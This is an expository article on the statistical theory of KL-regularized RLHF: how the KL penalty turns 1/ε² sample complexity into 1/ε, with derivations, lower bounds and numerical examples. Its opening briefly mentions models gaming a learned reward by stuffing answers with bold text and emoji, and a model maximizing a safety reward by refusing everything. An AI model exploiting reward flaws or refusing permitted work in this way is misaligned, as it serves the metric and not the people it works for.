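# How KL regularization changes sample complexity rates in the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback

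## What does a KL-regularized learner optimize, and how is sample complexity counted?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgements of its answers. A developer first trains the model on example answers, then fits a reward model (a function that scores any answer to any prompt) to human ratings or comparisons, and finally adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. In the most common version of the last step, the developer subtracts a penalty from the score. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model being trained and the model as it was before this step. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

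The penalty has two purposes. First, human judgements cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so a model trained only to maximize the learned score drifts to answers where the score is wrong. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) mentions models that fill their text with bold words and emoji. Second, even a correct score can be a bad thing to maximize on its own. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety reward, which a model can maximize by declining to answer anything.

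Sample complexity here is the number of human judgements this procedure needs to come within ε of the best possible result. Without the penalty, that number is on the order of 1/ε², and early analyses gave the same rate with the penalty. Since 2023, theorists have shown that on the order of 1/ε judgements can be enough if they measure success by the penalized score. The difference is large for anyone paying for labels, because making ε ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data at the 1/ε² rate and ten times as much at the 1/ε rate.

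### One prompt, one response

Most of these results model RLHF as a contextual bandit. In each round, a prompt $x$ is drawn from a fixed distribution $d_0$, the policy $\pi$ samples one response $a$, and the learner receives feedback. The policy is the language model viewed as a map from prompts to probability distributions over responses. The whole response counts as a single action, however many tokens it has, and does not affect which prompt comes next.

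The feedback may be a rating, that is, a noisy number whose mean is the true reward $r(x,a)$, which lies between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues cite NVIDIA's HelpSteer project, where people score each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Or it may be a preference label: the labeller sees two responses and picks one. To connect such choices with rewards, theorists usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal their difference in reward:

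$$\Pr(a_1 \text{ preferred to } a_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a_1)-r(x,a_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a response with reward 1 beats one with reward 0 with probability σ(1), about 0.73, so a single comparison is weak evidence. Comparisons also depend only on differences in reward, so adding the same bonus to every response to a prompt changes no preference. This is harmless because it doesn't change the best policy either.

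### The objective and its maximizer

Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy, the fixed model from which the penalty measures distance, and β > 0 for the KL coefficient, the weight of the penalty. The regularized objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\,r(x,a)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a \pi(a|x)\log\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}$. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. It is infinite as soon as π gives any probability to a response that the reference policy never produces, so the learner can reweight the responses of the reference policy but cannot add new ones.

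The meaning of η differs between papers, which makes their bounds easy to misread when compared. Xiong and colleagues write η for the coefficient itself. Zhao and colleagues put $\eta^{-1}$ in front of the divergence, as do Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*. Their η is 1/β, so a large η means weak regularization, and a bound proportional to η is proportional to 1/β. All formulas here use β.

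The objective has a maximizer in closed form, and the derivation is short enough to give in full. Fix a prompt and define

$$\pi^*(a|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}.$$

Take logarithms and solve for the reward: $r(x,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Now put this expression into the objective. The two logarithms that contain $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and for any policy π what remains at this prompt is

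$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero, and it equals zero only when π equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$, the optimal regularized policy, is the unique maximizer.

Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The optimal policy picks the better response 52.5% of the time at β = 10, 73% at β = 1, and 99.995% at β = 0.1, the value that Xiong and colleagues fixed in their experiments. It becomes the greedy policy, which always takes the highest reward, only as β goes to zero.

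### Gaps, samples and regret

The suboptimality gap of a learned policy $\hat\pi$ is $J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)$. By the derivation above, it equals β times the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)$ over prompts. A policy is ε-optimal if its gap is at most ε. The sample complexity is the number of labelled samples that suffice, or that any algorithm needs, to produce an ε-optimal policy with high probability.

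This measure differs from raw reward, the expected reward without the penalty. In the example with β = 1, the optimal policy has a gap of zero and a raw reward of 0.73, while a greedy policy would have a raw reward of 1. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with excellent guarantees for the regularized objective may do poorly on raw reward. They also point out that earlier work on KL-penalized algorithms that measured raw reward never achieved a sample complexity below order 1/ε².

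When the learner gathers its own data over T rounds by playing policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$, theorists often bound its KL-regularized regret, the sum of the gaps $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)$. Converting regret into sample complexity is an exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019). One solution is to choose one of the T rounds at random and keep its policy, whose expected gap is the regret divided by T. Regret of order √T therefore corresponds to 1/ε² samples, and regret of order log T to 1/ε samples up to a logarithmic factor.

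Sample complexity here means the number of labels. An RLHF run also uses generated responses and optimization steps, but the sample-complexity theorems don't count optimization steps or unlabeled responses. A lower-bound proof in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) makes the distinction between responses and labels explicit by treating a query that draws a response from a policy and a query that returns a response's reward as separate events.

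The two counts can differ greatly. One way to sample from $\pi^*$ is rejection sampling, which draws responses from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability that depends on its reward. Xiong and colleagues work out a case where the typical response falls short of the best by one unit of reward and β = 0.1. The acceptance rate is then about 0.00004, so more than 20,000 responses must be generated for each one kept. They raise the rate by passing through a chain of intermediate policies; with eleven steps, the acceptance rate at each is above 0.367. A learned reward model does all the scoring, so this sampling requires no human labels. To show how many labels a project can use, Xiong and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA 2, whose developers started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected 1.4 million more.

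### Why 1/ε² is the usual price

In a version of the problem with no prompts and no penalty, the learner chooses between two responses, called "arms" in bandit language. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and the learner knows this. The second gives a reward of 1 with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, and the learner does not know which. Suppose the final policy's expected reward must be within ε/4 of the best possible in both cases. Choosing the wrong arm lowers the expected reward by ε, so the policy must choose the second arm at least three quarters of the time if its probability is 1/2 + ε, and at most one quarter of the time if it is 1/2 − ε.

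KL divergence also gives a lower bound on how many ratings of the second arm this takes. Here it measures how well data can separate two hypotheses, which is unrelated to its use as a penalty. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) bounds the divergence between two coins with success probabilities p and q by $(p-q)^2/(q(1-q))$, which for these two cases is about 16ε² when ε is small. Divergences add up over independent ratings, so n ratings give about 16nε². By Pinsker's inequality, for any learner and any event, twice the squared difference between the event's probabilities in the two cases is at most this divergence. The probability that the final policy plays the second arm must differ by at least 1/2 between the cases, so 1/2 ≤ 16nε², or n ≥ 1/(32ε²). At ε = 0.01 that is more than 300 ratings of the second arm, and the true requirement is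 higher because the argument is loose with constants.

Order 1/ε² ratings are also enough, because the average of n ratings has an error of order 1/√n. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* uses the same reasoning to show that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(KT) with K arms and T rounds.

The argument works because it takes many ratings to tell the two cases apart and a wrong decision loses the full ε. The KL penalty changes only the second of these. The optimal regularized policy never puts all its probability on one arm, so a small error in the estimate shifts the policy only slightly.

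### Reward classes and the planning oracle

A language model has far more possible responses than anyone could rate, so the learner must generalize, which requires some assumption about the reward. The usual assumption is realizability, which means that the true reward function belongs to a given set of candidates $\mathcal{R}$, called the reward class. In the linear class, for example, $r(x,a)=\langle\theta,\phi(x,a)\rangle$, where $\phi$ turns a prompt and response into $d$ known features and the learner must find the $d$ weights in $\theta$. For a large neural reward model, realizability is an idealization that nobody can check directly.

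The bounds depend on the size of the class through log N, where the covering number N is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within a chosen tolerance of one of them at every prompt and response. The dependence is logarithmic because the chance that a given wrong candidate still fits the data falls exponentially with the number of samples, so doubling the number of candidates requires only a fixed number of extra labels. For the linear class, log N is roughly d times a logarithm, which matches the intuition that d unknown weights need data in proportion to d.

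The learner picks the reward function $\hat r$ in the class that best fits the labels, using least squares for ratings and maximum likelihood for preferences. Its reward error is $\Delta=\hat r-r$. If the n labelled responses came from the reference policy, the average of Δ² under that policy is of order (log N)/n, so it already shrinks at the fast rate.

Finally, the theorems assume a planning oracle, which takes any reward function and returns the exact maximizer of the regularized objective. Given $\hat r$, it returns $\hat\pi$, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta}$. In practice, developers approximate this step with reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO or with the rejection sampling described above, and the approximation can be poor. Assuming an exact oracle removes this difficulty from the analysis, so the theorems can isolate the number of labels needed.

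### The first bounds ignored the curvature

Xiong and colleagues put all of this together for linear rewards and Bradley–Terry preferences, and treated the KL-regularized objective as the actual goal. Earlier RLHF theory had mostly aimed at the greedy policy. Their starting point is an exact formula for the gap. Adding and subtracting the estimated reward, and applying the derivation above to $\hat r$ in place of $r$, gives

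$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\Delta]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Delta]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi),$$

with every term averaged over prompts. The first two terms are the reward error as the learned policy and the optimal policy encounter it. The third comes from the curvature of the penalty, and it only ever makes the gap smaller.

Their online algorithm works in batches. In each batch, a main policy follows the current reward estimate, and a second policy supplies responses for comparison where that estimate is most uncertain. About d log d batches of $d/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons each suffice, where γ is the smallest slope of σ over the range the rewards can reach. The total is $d^2/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons, up to logarithms, and the theorem guarantees a gap of at most about ε minus the curvature term. However, the batch size was chosen as if the curvature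 term were zero, and the number of samples does not depend on β.

As Zhao and colleagues reconstruct them, these proofs first drop the curvature term, which is legitimate in an upper bound. They then replace Δ by its absolute value in the two remaining terms and bound each term by a constant times the average of |Δ| under the reference policy. The constant depends on how well that policy covers the responses in question. Finally, they bound the average of |Δ| by the square root of the average of Δ². The average of Δ² shrinks as 1/n, so its square root shrinks as 1/√n, and under this bound a gap of ε takes order 1/ε² labels.

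Adding up the absolute errors under the two policies can give a bound much larger than the actual gap in the KL-regularized objective. Suppose β = 1, the reference policy produces two responses equally often, and their true rewards are equal, but the estimate is too high by 0.1 on one of them. The learned policy then picks that response 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for the optimal policy. Adding the absolute errors gives a bound of about 0.1, but the actual gap is 0.00125, roughly eighty times smaller, because the two policies are nearly the same and their expected errors nearly cancel. Zhao and colleagues use this closeness to obtain a sample complexity of order 1/ε once ε is small enough.

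## Why can a KL penalty turn a 1/ε² rate into a 1/ε rate?

With or without a KL penalty, n labels leave errors of order 1/√n in the estimated rewards, but the penalty changes how much those errors affect the final policy. An error of size M can produce a suboptimality gap proportional to M if the goal is raw reward, but a gap of at most M²/(2β) if the goal is the regularized objective, and M² is of order 1/n. The proof uses two short, exact formulas for the suboptimality gap.

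### The gap is itself a KL divergence

The derivation of the optimal regularized policy has already supplied the first formula:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big).$$

This equality holds for every policy, however the learner arrived at it. It predates the fast rates. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, credits it to work from 2017 and 2020 and interprets it to mean that finding an ε-optimal policy is the same task as learning the distribution π* to within a KL divergence of ε/β.

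From this perspective, we would expect a rate of 1/ε. KL divergence is smallest when two distributions agree, and near that minimum it grows with the square of the distance between them. If a coin lands heads with probability p and an estimate p̂ is close to p, the divergence is about $(\hat p-p)^2/(2p(1-p))$. An estimate from n samples with an error of order 1/√n therefore has a divergence of order 1/n, so reaching a divergence of ε takes on the order of 1/ε samples.

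In the coin example, the denominator is tiny when p is close to zero. This could cause problems more generally, because π* gives a tiny probability to almost every possible response. A proof must use the specific way the learner obtains its policy to show that these small denominators are harmless.

### The gap as an integral of variances

The learned policy π̂ is optimal for the estimated reward $\hat r=r+\Delta$. Fix a prompt and move gradually from the true reward to the estimate by setting $r_t=r+t\Delta$ for t between 0 and 1. Let $\pi_t$, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_t/\beta}$, be the optimal policy for $r_t$. Then $\pi_0$ is π* and $\pi_1$ is π̂. Let

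$$V(t)=\beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)\,e^{r_t(x,a)/\beta}$$

be the best regularized value attainable when the reward is $r_t$. Its first two derivatives are

$$V'(t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\Delta],\qquad V''(t)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(\Delta).$$

The variance appears because, as t grows, the policy moves probability towards responses whose error Δ is above average, at a speed proportional to 1/β. The average of Δ therefore rises faster when Δ varies more across responses.

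Judged by the estimated reward, π̂ attains V(1). Judged by the true reward it attains $V(1)-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\Delta]$, since the penalty is the same in both cases and the rewards differ by Δ. That is $V(1)-V'(1)$. The best possible value is V(0), so the gap at this prompt is $V(0)-V(1)+V'(1)$. On the graph of V, it is the height of the curve at t = 0 above the tangent drawn at t = 1. Integration by parts turns this height into

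$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^1 t\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(\Delta)\,dt,$$

with the right-hand side averaged over prompts.

The quadratic bound follows at once. Let M be the largest absolute value of Δ over all prompts and responses. A variance never exceeds the mean square, so $\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(\Delta)\le M^2$ whatever $\pi_t$ happens to be. The integral of t from 0 to 1 is 1/2. Therefore

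$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{M^2}{2\beta}.$$

The bound holds even if some responses have arbitrarily small probability under π*, so small denominators are not a problem. If the learner overestimates every response to a prompt by the same amount, the variance and the gap are both zero. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, so M²/(2β) can be replaced by the squared range of Δ divided by 8β.

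To turn this into a sample complexity, take K responses to a single prompt and collect n/K ratings of each, with noise of variance 1. Each average then has an expected squared error of K/n. The variance of Δ under any fixed policy is at most its mean square, so gaps of order K/(βn) are typical, and a gap of ε takes on the order of K/(βε) labels. (Asking for the maximum error over all K responses adds a factor of order log K.)

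For a general reward class, the analysis starts with least squares. Zhao and colleagues assume ratings between 0 and 1 and consider the policy that supplied n of the responses. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the average of Δ² under that policy is at most 43 log(2N/δ)/n, plus a term that a finer cover makes negligible. The older analyses also had this 1/n rate, but lost it when they converted the bound on the average into a bound on the gap.

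### Where the older decomposition loses the square

Those analyses start from the exact formula

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\Delta]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Delta]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi).$$

Their first step is to drop the divergence, and it is tempting to blame the slow rate on that, since the divergence is where the penalty enters. The path from r to r̂ shows that this step is nearly harmless. The two expectations are V′(1) and V′(0), so

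$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\Delta]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Delta]=\frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^1\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(\Delta)\,dt\le\frac{M^2}{\beta}.$$

The difference of expectations is quadratic in the error even without the divergence term. When the errors are small, the variance hardly changes along the path, so the difference is about twice the gap. In the earlier example with two equally good responses, the gap was 0.00125 and the difference of expectations is 0.0025.

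The next step loses the square because it replaces Δ with its absolute value, which keeps the two expectations from cancelling. In the same example, the bound rises from 0.0025 to about 0.1. Later steps in the proof cannot recover the square, because the average of |Δ| is of order 1/√n. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if the reference policy covers every policy up to a factor C, the bound is of order C/√n, so the sample complexity is of order C²/ε².

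Keeping all three terms repairs the older formula. Let d be the sum over responses of $|\hat\pi(a|x)-\pi^*(a|x)|$. The difference of expectations is at most Md, and by Pinsker's inequality the divergence term is at least βd²/2. So the gap is at most Md − βd²/2, which has a maximum of M²/(2β) at d = M/β. This is the same bound as before, with the same constant. Here the divergence term does matter, because it stops d from being large.

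### What strong convexity does

Most explanations of the fast rate mention strong convexity, sometimes so loosely that they suggest an inequality in the wrong direction. A function is strongly convex if it lies above each of its tangents by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance from the point of contact. The penalty β·KL(π‖π_ref) is strongly convex in π because its value at a new policy π′ exceeds its tangent at π by β·KL(π′‖π), which is at least (β/2)d² by Pinsker's inequality, where d is the distance between π′ and π.

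What the proof needs is a property of a different function, the optimal value as a function of the rewards. Without a penalty, this value is the largest reward, and it has a kink wherever two responses tie for first place. Take two responses with rewards δ/2 and −δ/2. The unregularized value is |δ|/2, whose slope jumps at δ = 0. With a uniform reference policy and a penalty, the value becomes

$$\beta\log\cosh\!\Big(\frac{\delta}{2\beta}\Big),$$

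which is about δ²/(8β) close to zero and approaches |δ|/2 minus a constant far from it. The penalty has rounded off the kink over a width of order β.

Convex duality extends this result to any strongly convex penalty. The gradient of the optimal value with respect to the rewards is the optimal policy, and if the penalty has modulus β, this gradient changes by at most 1/β times the change in the rewards. An error of at most M in the rewards therefore moves the policy by at most M/β. The gap is the difference between the optimal value and its tangent, so it is at most M²/(2β).

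Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) use this dual form of the argument in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*. They study a family of penalties that includes KL divergence. For many of these penalties the optimal policy has no closed formula, but the duality argument doesn't need one. They write the gap as the optimal value at the true reward minus the tangent taken at the estimated reward, and bound this difference using the second derivative of the value.

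Strong convexity of the penalty also makes the regularized objective strongly concave in the policy. On its own, that yields

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\Big[\Big(\sum_a|\pi(a|x)-\pi^*(a|x)|\Big)^2\Big],$$

a lower bound on the gap. It says that a policy far from π* must be bad. It does not say that a policy close to π* must be good, and for arbitrary policies there is no upper bound of the same form with a constant that depends only on β.

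In the earlier example with rewards 1 and 0, the optimal regularized policy at β = 0.1 picks the worse response 0.0045% of the time. A policy that picks it 1% of the time differs from the optimal one by about 0.02 in probability, summed over both responses. Strong concavity guarantees only that the gap is at least 0.00002, but the actual gap is 0.0044, more than 200 times as large. Most of it comes from the logarithm of the ratio between 1% and 0.0045%, which the squared distance in the bound doesn't capture.

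A learner who fits rewards and then solves the regularized problem would return that policy only after a serious mistake, estimating the reward difference as 0.46 when it is 1. Small mistakes don't cause the same problem because of the form of the optimal policy. If π* picks a response with probability p and the learner misjudges the reward difference by a small amount D, the probability changes by about p(1 − p)D/β, which is tiny when p is tiny. Substituting this change into the coin formula cancels the small denominator and leaves a gap of about p(1 − p)D²/(2β).

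Zhao, Ji and colleagues use strong concavity to explain intuitively why the gap can be of the order of the squared distance between the policies. They caution that this treats π* as if it were an unconstrained maximizer, and they use a different argument in their proof for the KL penalty. The intuition gives the right rate, but to turn it into a proof, one would also need the fact that π̂ exactly maximizes an objective whose rewards are close to the true ones.

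### How the argument entered the theory of RLHF

For years, the statistical effect of regularization was an open question. Zhao and colleagues note that a 2017 analysis by Neu, Jonsson and Gómez explained entropy regularization (a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy) in terms of standard optimization algorithms but left its statistical justification open. Other work showed that regularization lets policy optimization converge in fewer steps, but it assumed exact or unbiased gradients, or uniformly small errors in the estimated values, and did not count the labels needed.

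In *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023) were the first to obtain a 1/ε sample complexity that they attributed to regularization. They used the smoothness of the regularized value in multi-step problems.

For KL-regularized contextual bandits, the model of RLHF used here, the step is Lemma 3.9 of Zhao and colleagues, and they present the resulting sample complexity as the first of order 1/ε in this setting. They write the gap as a function of the reward error, differentiate with respect to the error on each response, and apply the mean value theorem. With β in place of their 1/η, the lemma states that for some γ between 0 and 1

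$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\gamma(\cdot|x)}\big[\Delta(x,a)^2\big],$$

where $\pi_\gamma$ is the optimal policy for the intermediate reward r + γΔ.

This comes from the variance integral. The gap of $\pi_t$ is zero at t = 0 and changes at the rate (t/β)·Var(Δ), with the variance taken under $\pi_t$ and averaged over prompts. By the mean value theorem, the gap at t = 1 equals (γ/β) times the variance under $\pi_\gamma$ for some γ between 0 and 1. The lemma also states an equality, but the printed version omits the leading factor γ, which appears in the appendix proof. In the earlier example, where the gap is 0.00125, the printed equality would give about 0.0025. The lemma's inequality still holds because γ is at most 1, and the rest of the paper uses only the inequality.

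The lemma replaces the largest error in M²/(2β) with an average, which helps greatly when there are more possible responses than anyone could rate. However, the average is over $\pi_\gamma$, a policy that depends on the unknown reward and generated none of the data, so bounding it requires assumptions about which responses the data cover. Liu gives a variant that removes the intermediate policy once the estimate is good enough. If Δ varies by no more than β across the responses to a prompt, the gap is at most 3/(4β) times the variance of Δ under the learned policy. The constant is 3/4, compared with 1/2 in the limit of very small errors.

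Zhao, Ji and colleagues checked the rate in simulations of two-armed bandits. Their algorithm lowers each reward estimate by its uncertainty before choosing a policy. They ran it on an instance built to be hard, averaged 100 independent trials at each sample size, and fitted a line to the logarithm of the gap against the logarithm of n. The fitted slopes were close to −1, the slope expected when the gap is proportional to 1/n. This confirms that the rate appears at ordinary sample sizes, but it is not evidence about language models, because the simulation satisfies all the theorem's assumptions by construction.

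### Two arms and 10,000 labels

In a small example, two responses have equal true rewards, and the reference policy produces each half the time. The learner has 10,000 ratings, 5,000 of each response. The ratings have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and β = 0.1.

Each estimated reward has a variance of 1/5,000, so the estimated difference D between the two responses has a variance of 0.0004 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The optimal regularized policy picks each response half the time. The learned policy picks the first with probability σ(D/β), typically between 45% and 55%. The variance of Δ under a uniform policy is D²/4, so the integral gives a gap of about D²/(8β). The expected gap is 0.0004/0.8 = 0.0005, or 0.00049 with the next term of the expansion. The older method gives about 0.023 for the same data.

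Equal rewards are close to the worst case for this learner. With a uniform reference policy, the gap is about p(1 − p)D²/(2β), which is largest at p = 1/2, where the rewards are equal and the optimal policy picks each action with the same probability.

Without the penalty, the learner chooses whichever response has the higher average rating. If the true rewards are equal, it loses nothing, since either choice is optimal. If they differ by δ, it loses δ whenever it picks the wrong one, which happens with probability Φ(−δ/0.02), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The expected loss is small when δ is very small, because each mistake loses little, and when δ is large, because mistakes are rare. It peaks at δ ≈ 0.015, where the learner is wrong 23% of the time and loses 0.0034 on average.

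With four times as many labels, the regularized gap falls by a factor of four, to about 0.00012, while the unregularized worst case falls only by a factor of two, to 0.0017. The slow rate occurs only if the reward difference shrinks as the number of labels grows. At any fixed difference, the probability of choosing the wrong response falls exponentially, and Liu cites work by Hu, Kallus and Uehara that obtains fast rates without a penalty by assuming similar conditions. The KL-regularized rate holds without such an assumption, however close the two rewards are.

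It would be a mistake to conclude from 0.0005 and 0.0034 that the penalty made the learner about seven times better. The smaller number is a loss in the regularized objective and the larger one a loss in raw reward. The difference shows when both learners face the same problem, with a true reward difference of 0.015, and each is scored on both objectives:

| Policy learned from 10,000 labels | Expected gap in the regularized objective (β = 0.1) | Expected shortfall in raw reward |
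|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the estimated reward with the KL penalty | 0.0005 | 0.0069 |
| Always the response with the higher average rating | 0.066 | 0.0034 |

Each learner does better on its own objective. The greedy policy does poorly on the regularized objective because it puts all its probability on one response and incurs nearly the full penalty for doing so. The regularized policy's shortfall in raw reward is twice the greedy policy's, and almost none of it comes from sampling error. Even the optimal regularized policy, computed from the true rewards, would pick the better response only 53.7% of the time and have the same shortfall of 0.0069. With a hundred times as many labels, the learned regularized policy's gap on the regularized objective would fall to 0.000005, but its shortfall in raw reward would not change, while the greedy policy's shortfall at this reward difference would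 practically vanish.

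## How does the rate depend on the KL coefficient?

The quadratic bound M²/(2β) gets worse as the penalty gets weaker. If no reward estimate is off by more than M = 0.1, the bound limits the suboptimality gap to 0.005 at β = 1, but only to 5 at β = 0.001, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For small coefficients the older linear bound is better, because it limits the gap to 2M whatever β is. Both bounds hold at once, so

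$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \min\Big\{2M,\ \frac{M^2}{2\beta}\Big\}.$$

The two are equal at M = 4β. Roughly, the loss is linear in the reward error when the error is larger than β and quadratic when it is smaller.

### One law for both rates

Write v for the size of the reward class, log N, multiplied by logarithms and by a factor for how well the data cover the relevant responses. After n labels, M is of order √(v/n), and the gap is at most of order

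$$\min\Big\{\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}},\ \frac{v}{\beta n}\Big\}.$$

The first expression falls to ε after v/ε² labels and the second after v/(βε). The learner needs only the smaller of these two numbers, which is

$$n\ \approx\ \frac{v}{\varepsilon\,\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\}}.$$

Liu gives the law in this form for multi-step problems, with an extra factor for the horizon length. The fast rate holds only when ε is below β. For larger ε, the sample complexity is 1/ε², the same as without the penalty.

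For a fixed β, a learner's gap first shrinks as 1/√n as it collects labels. After about v/β² labels the gap is of order β, and from then on it shrinks as 1/n. The sample complexity therefore scales as 1/ε as ε goes to 0 for every positive β, but if β is small, the learner may run out of labels long before the 1/n rate begins. The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues has a first stage for this initial period, which uses on the order of 1/β² labels, times class size and a coverage factor, to bring every reward error below β.

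For a target of ε = 0.01, leaving out v and all constants, the law gives these numbers:

| KL coefficient β | Labels for a gap of 0.01 | Saving compared with no penalty | Labels before the fast rate begins (1/β²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100-fold | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10-fold | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | none | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | none | 1,000,000 |

The crossover at ε = β is only right to an order of magnitude. In the earlier example of two responses, a uniform reference policy and ratings with standard deviation 1, the expected gap is at most 1/(2βn), so 50/β labels are enough for a gap of 0.01. Without a penalty, picking the response with the higher average rating takes about 1,160 labels in the worst case. The penalty therefore starts to reduce the number of labels needed at a β of about 0.04, four times ε.

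The rows also have four different objectives, since changing β changes what the learner tries to maximize. A developer who uses the penalized optimum only to approximate the highest raw reward has to choose β no larger than about ε, and Liu points out that this choice brings back the 1/ε² rate.

### Can a better algorithm beat the law?

Zhao and colleagues show that none can, within a certain range. Their Theorem 3.6, with β in place of 1/η, covers every ε below 1/256 and every β below 1/4. For any algorithm there is then a KL-regularized contextual bandit on which the algorithm needs at least on the order of

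$$\min\Big\{\frac{\log N}{\beta\varepsilon},\ \frac{\log N}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\}$$

labels to reach a gap of ε. This is the law again, with log N as the only part of v that survives. Since 1/256 is about 0.004, the theorem does not formally apply to a target of 0.01, nor to β = 1. (The two-hypothesis argument below needs neither condition.)

The hard problem in the proof has M equally likely prompts with two possible responses each. One response earns a rating of 1 with probability 1/2 and the other with the slightly higher probability 1/2 + c, and the learner does not know which is which. The reward class contains every way of assigning the better response to the prompts, which makes 2^M reward functions, so log N is of order M. (The last line of the printed proof equates N with M, but the theorem needs log N there.) The learner cannot use labels from one prompt to learn about another, and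 each prompt gets on average only 1/M of the labels.

The proof sets c to 8√(βε) when ε is below β/64 and to 64ε otherwise. In the first case, the learner needs at least M/(2048βε) labels. The constant is loose. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is about five labels per prompt, while averaging the ratings achieves the target with about 1,250. The theorem is therefore much more useful for understanding how the required number of labels grows as β or ε shrinks than for estimating the number itself.

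### Two hypotheses and one function

The reason for the two regimes is easiest to see with a single prompt. The reference policy produces two responses equally often. Under one hypothesis the first response is better by g, and under the other it is worse by g, so the optimal regularized policy picks it with probability σ(g/β) or σ(−g/β). Suppose the learner's policy picks it with probability q. The gap is β times a KL divergence under either hypothesis, so the two gaps add up to

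$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\sigma(g/\beta)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\sigma(-g/\beta)\big).$$

Here KL(q‖p) is the divergence between two coins with those probabilities. The sum is convex in q and does not change when q becomes 1 − q, so its minimum is at q = 1/2. Each gap then equals β log cosh(g/2β). Whatever the learner does, therefore, its losses under the two hypotheses add up to at least

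$$2\beta\log\cosh\!\Big(\frac{g}{2\beta}\Big).$$

This is twice the smoothed value from the earlier kink example, so it is about g²/(4β) when g is much smaller than β and nearly g when g is much larger. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.01 forces a total loss of 0.00025, while a difference of 1 forces a loss of 0.86. Liu covers both cases with one inequality, log cosh v ≥ 0.3·min{v², v}. The proof by Zhao and colleagues already contains the same function, written as a sum of two logarithms, which they bound differently in each regime.

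The rest follows the earlier argument for the 1/ε² rate without a penalty. Let the ratings have Gaussian noise with variance 1, and let the two rewards be g/2 above and below a common mean. Each rating then adds g²/2 to the divergence between the two hypotheses. With g = 1/√n the total after n ratings is 1/2, and by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any event differs by at most 1/2 between them. The learner's expected gap, averaged over the two hypotheses, is then at least a quarter of the total loss above:

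$$\frac{\beta}{2}\log\cosh\!\Big(\frac{1}{2\beta\sqrt n}\Big)\ \ge\ \min\Big\{\frac{0.0375}{\beta n},\ \frac{0.075}{\sqrt n}\Big\}.$$

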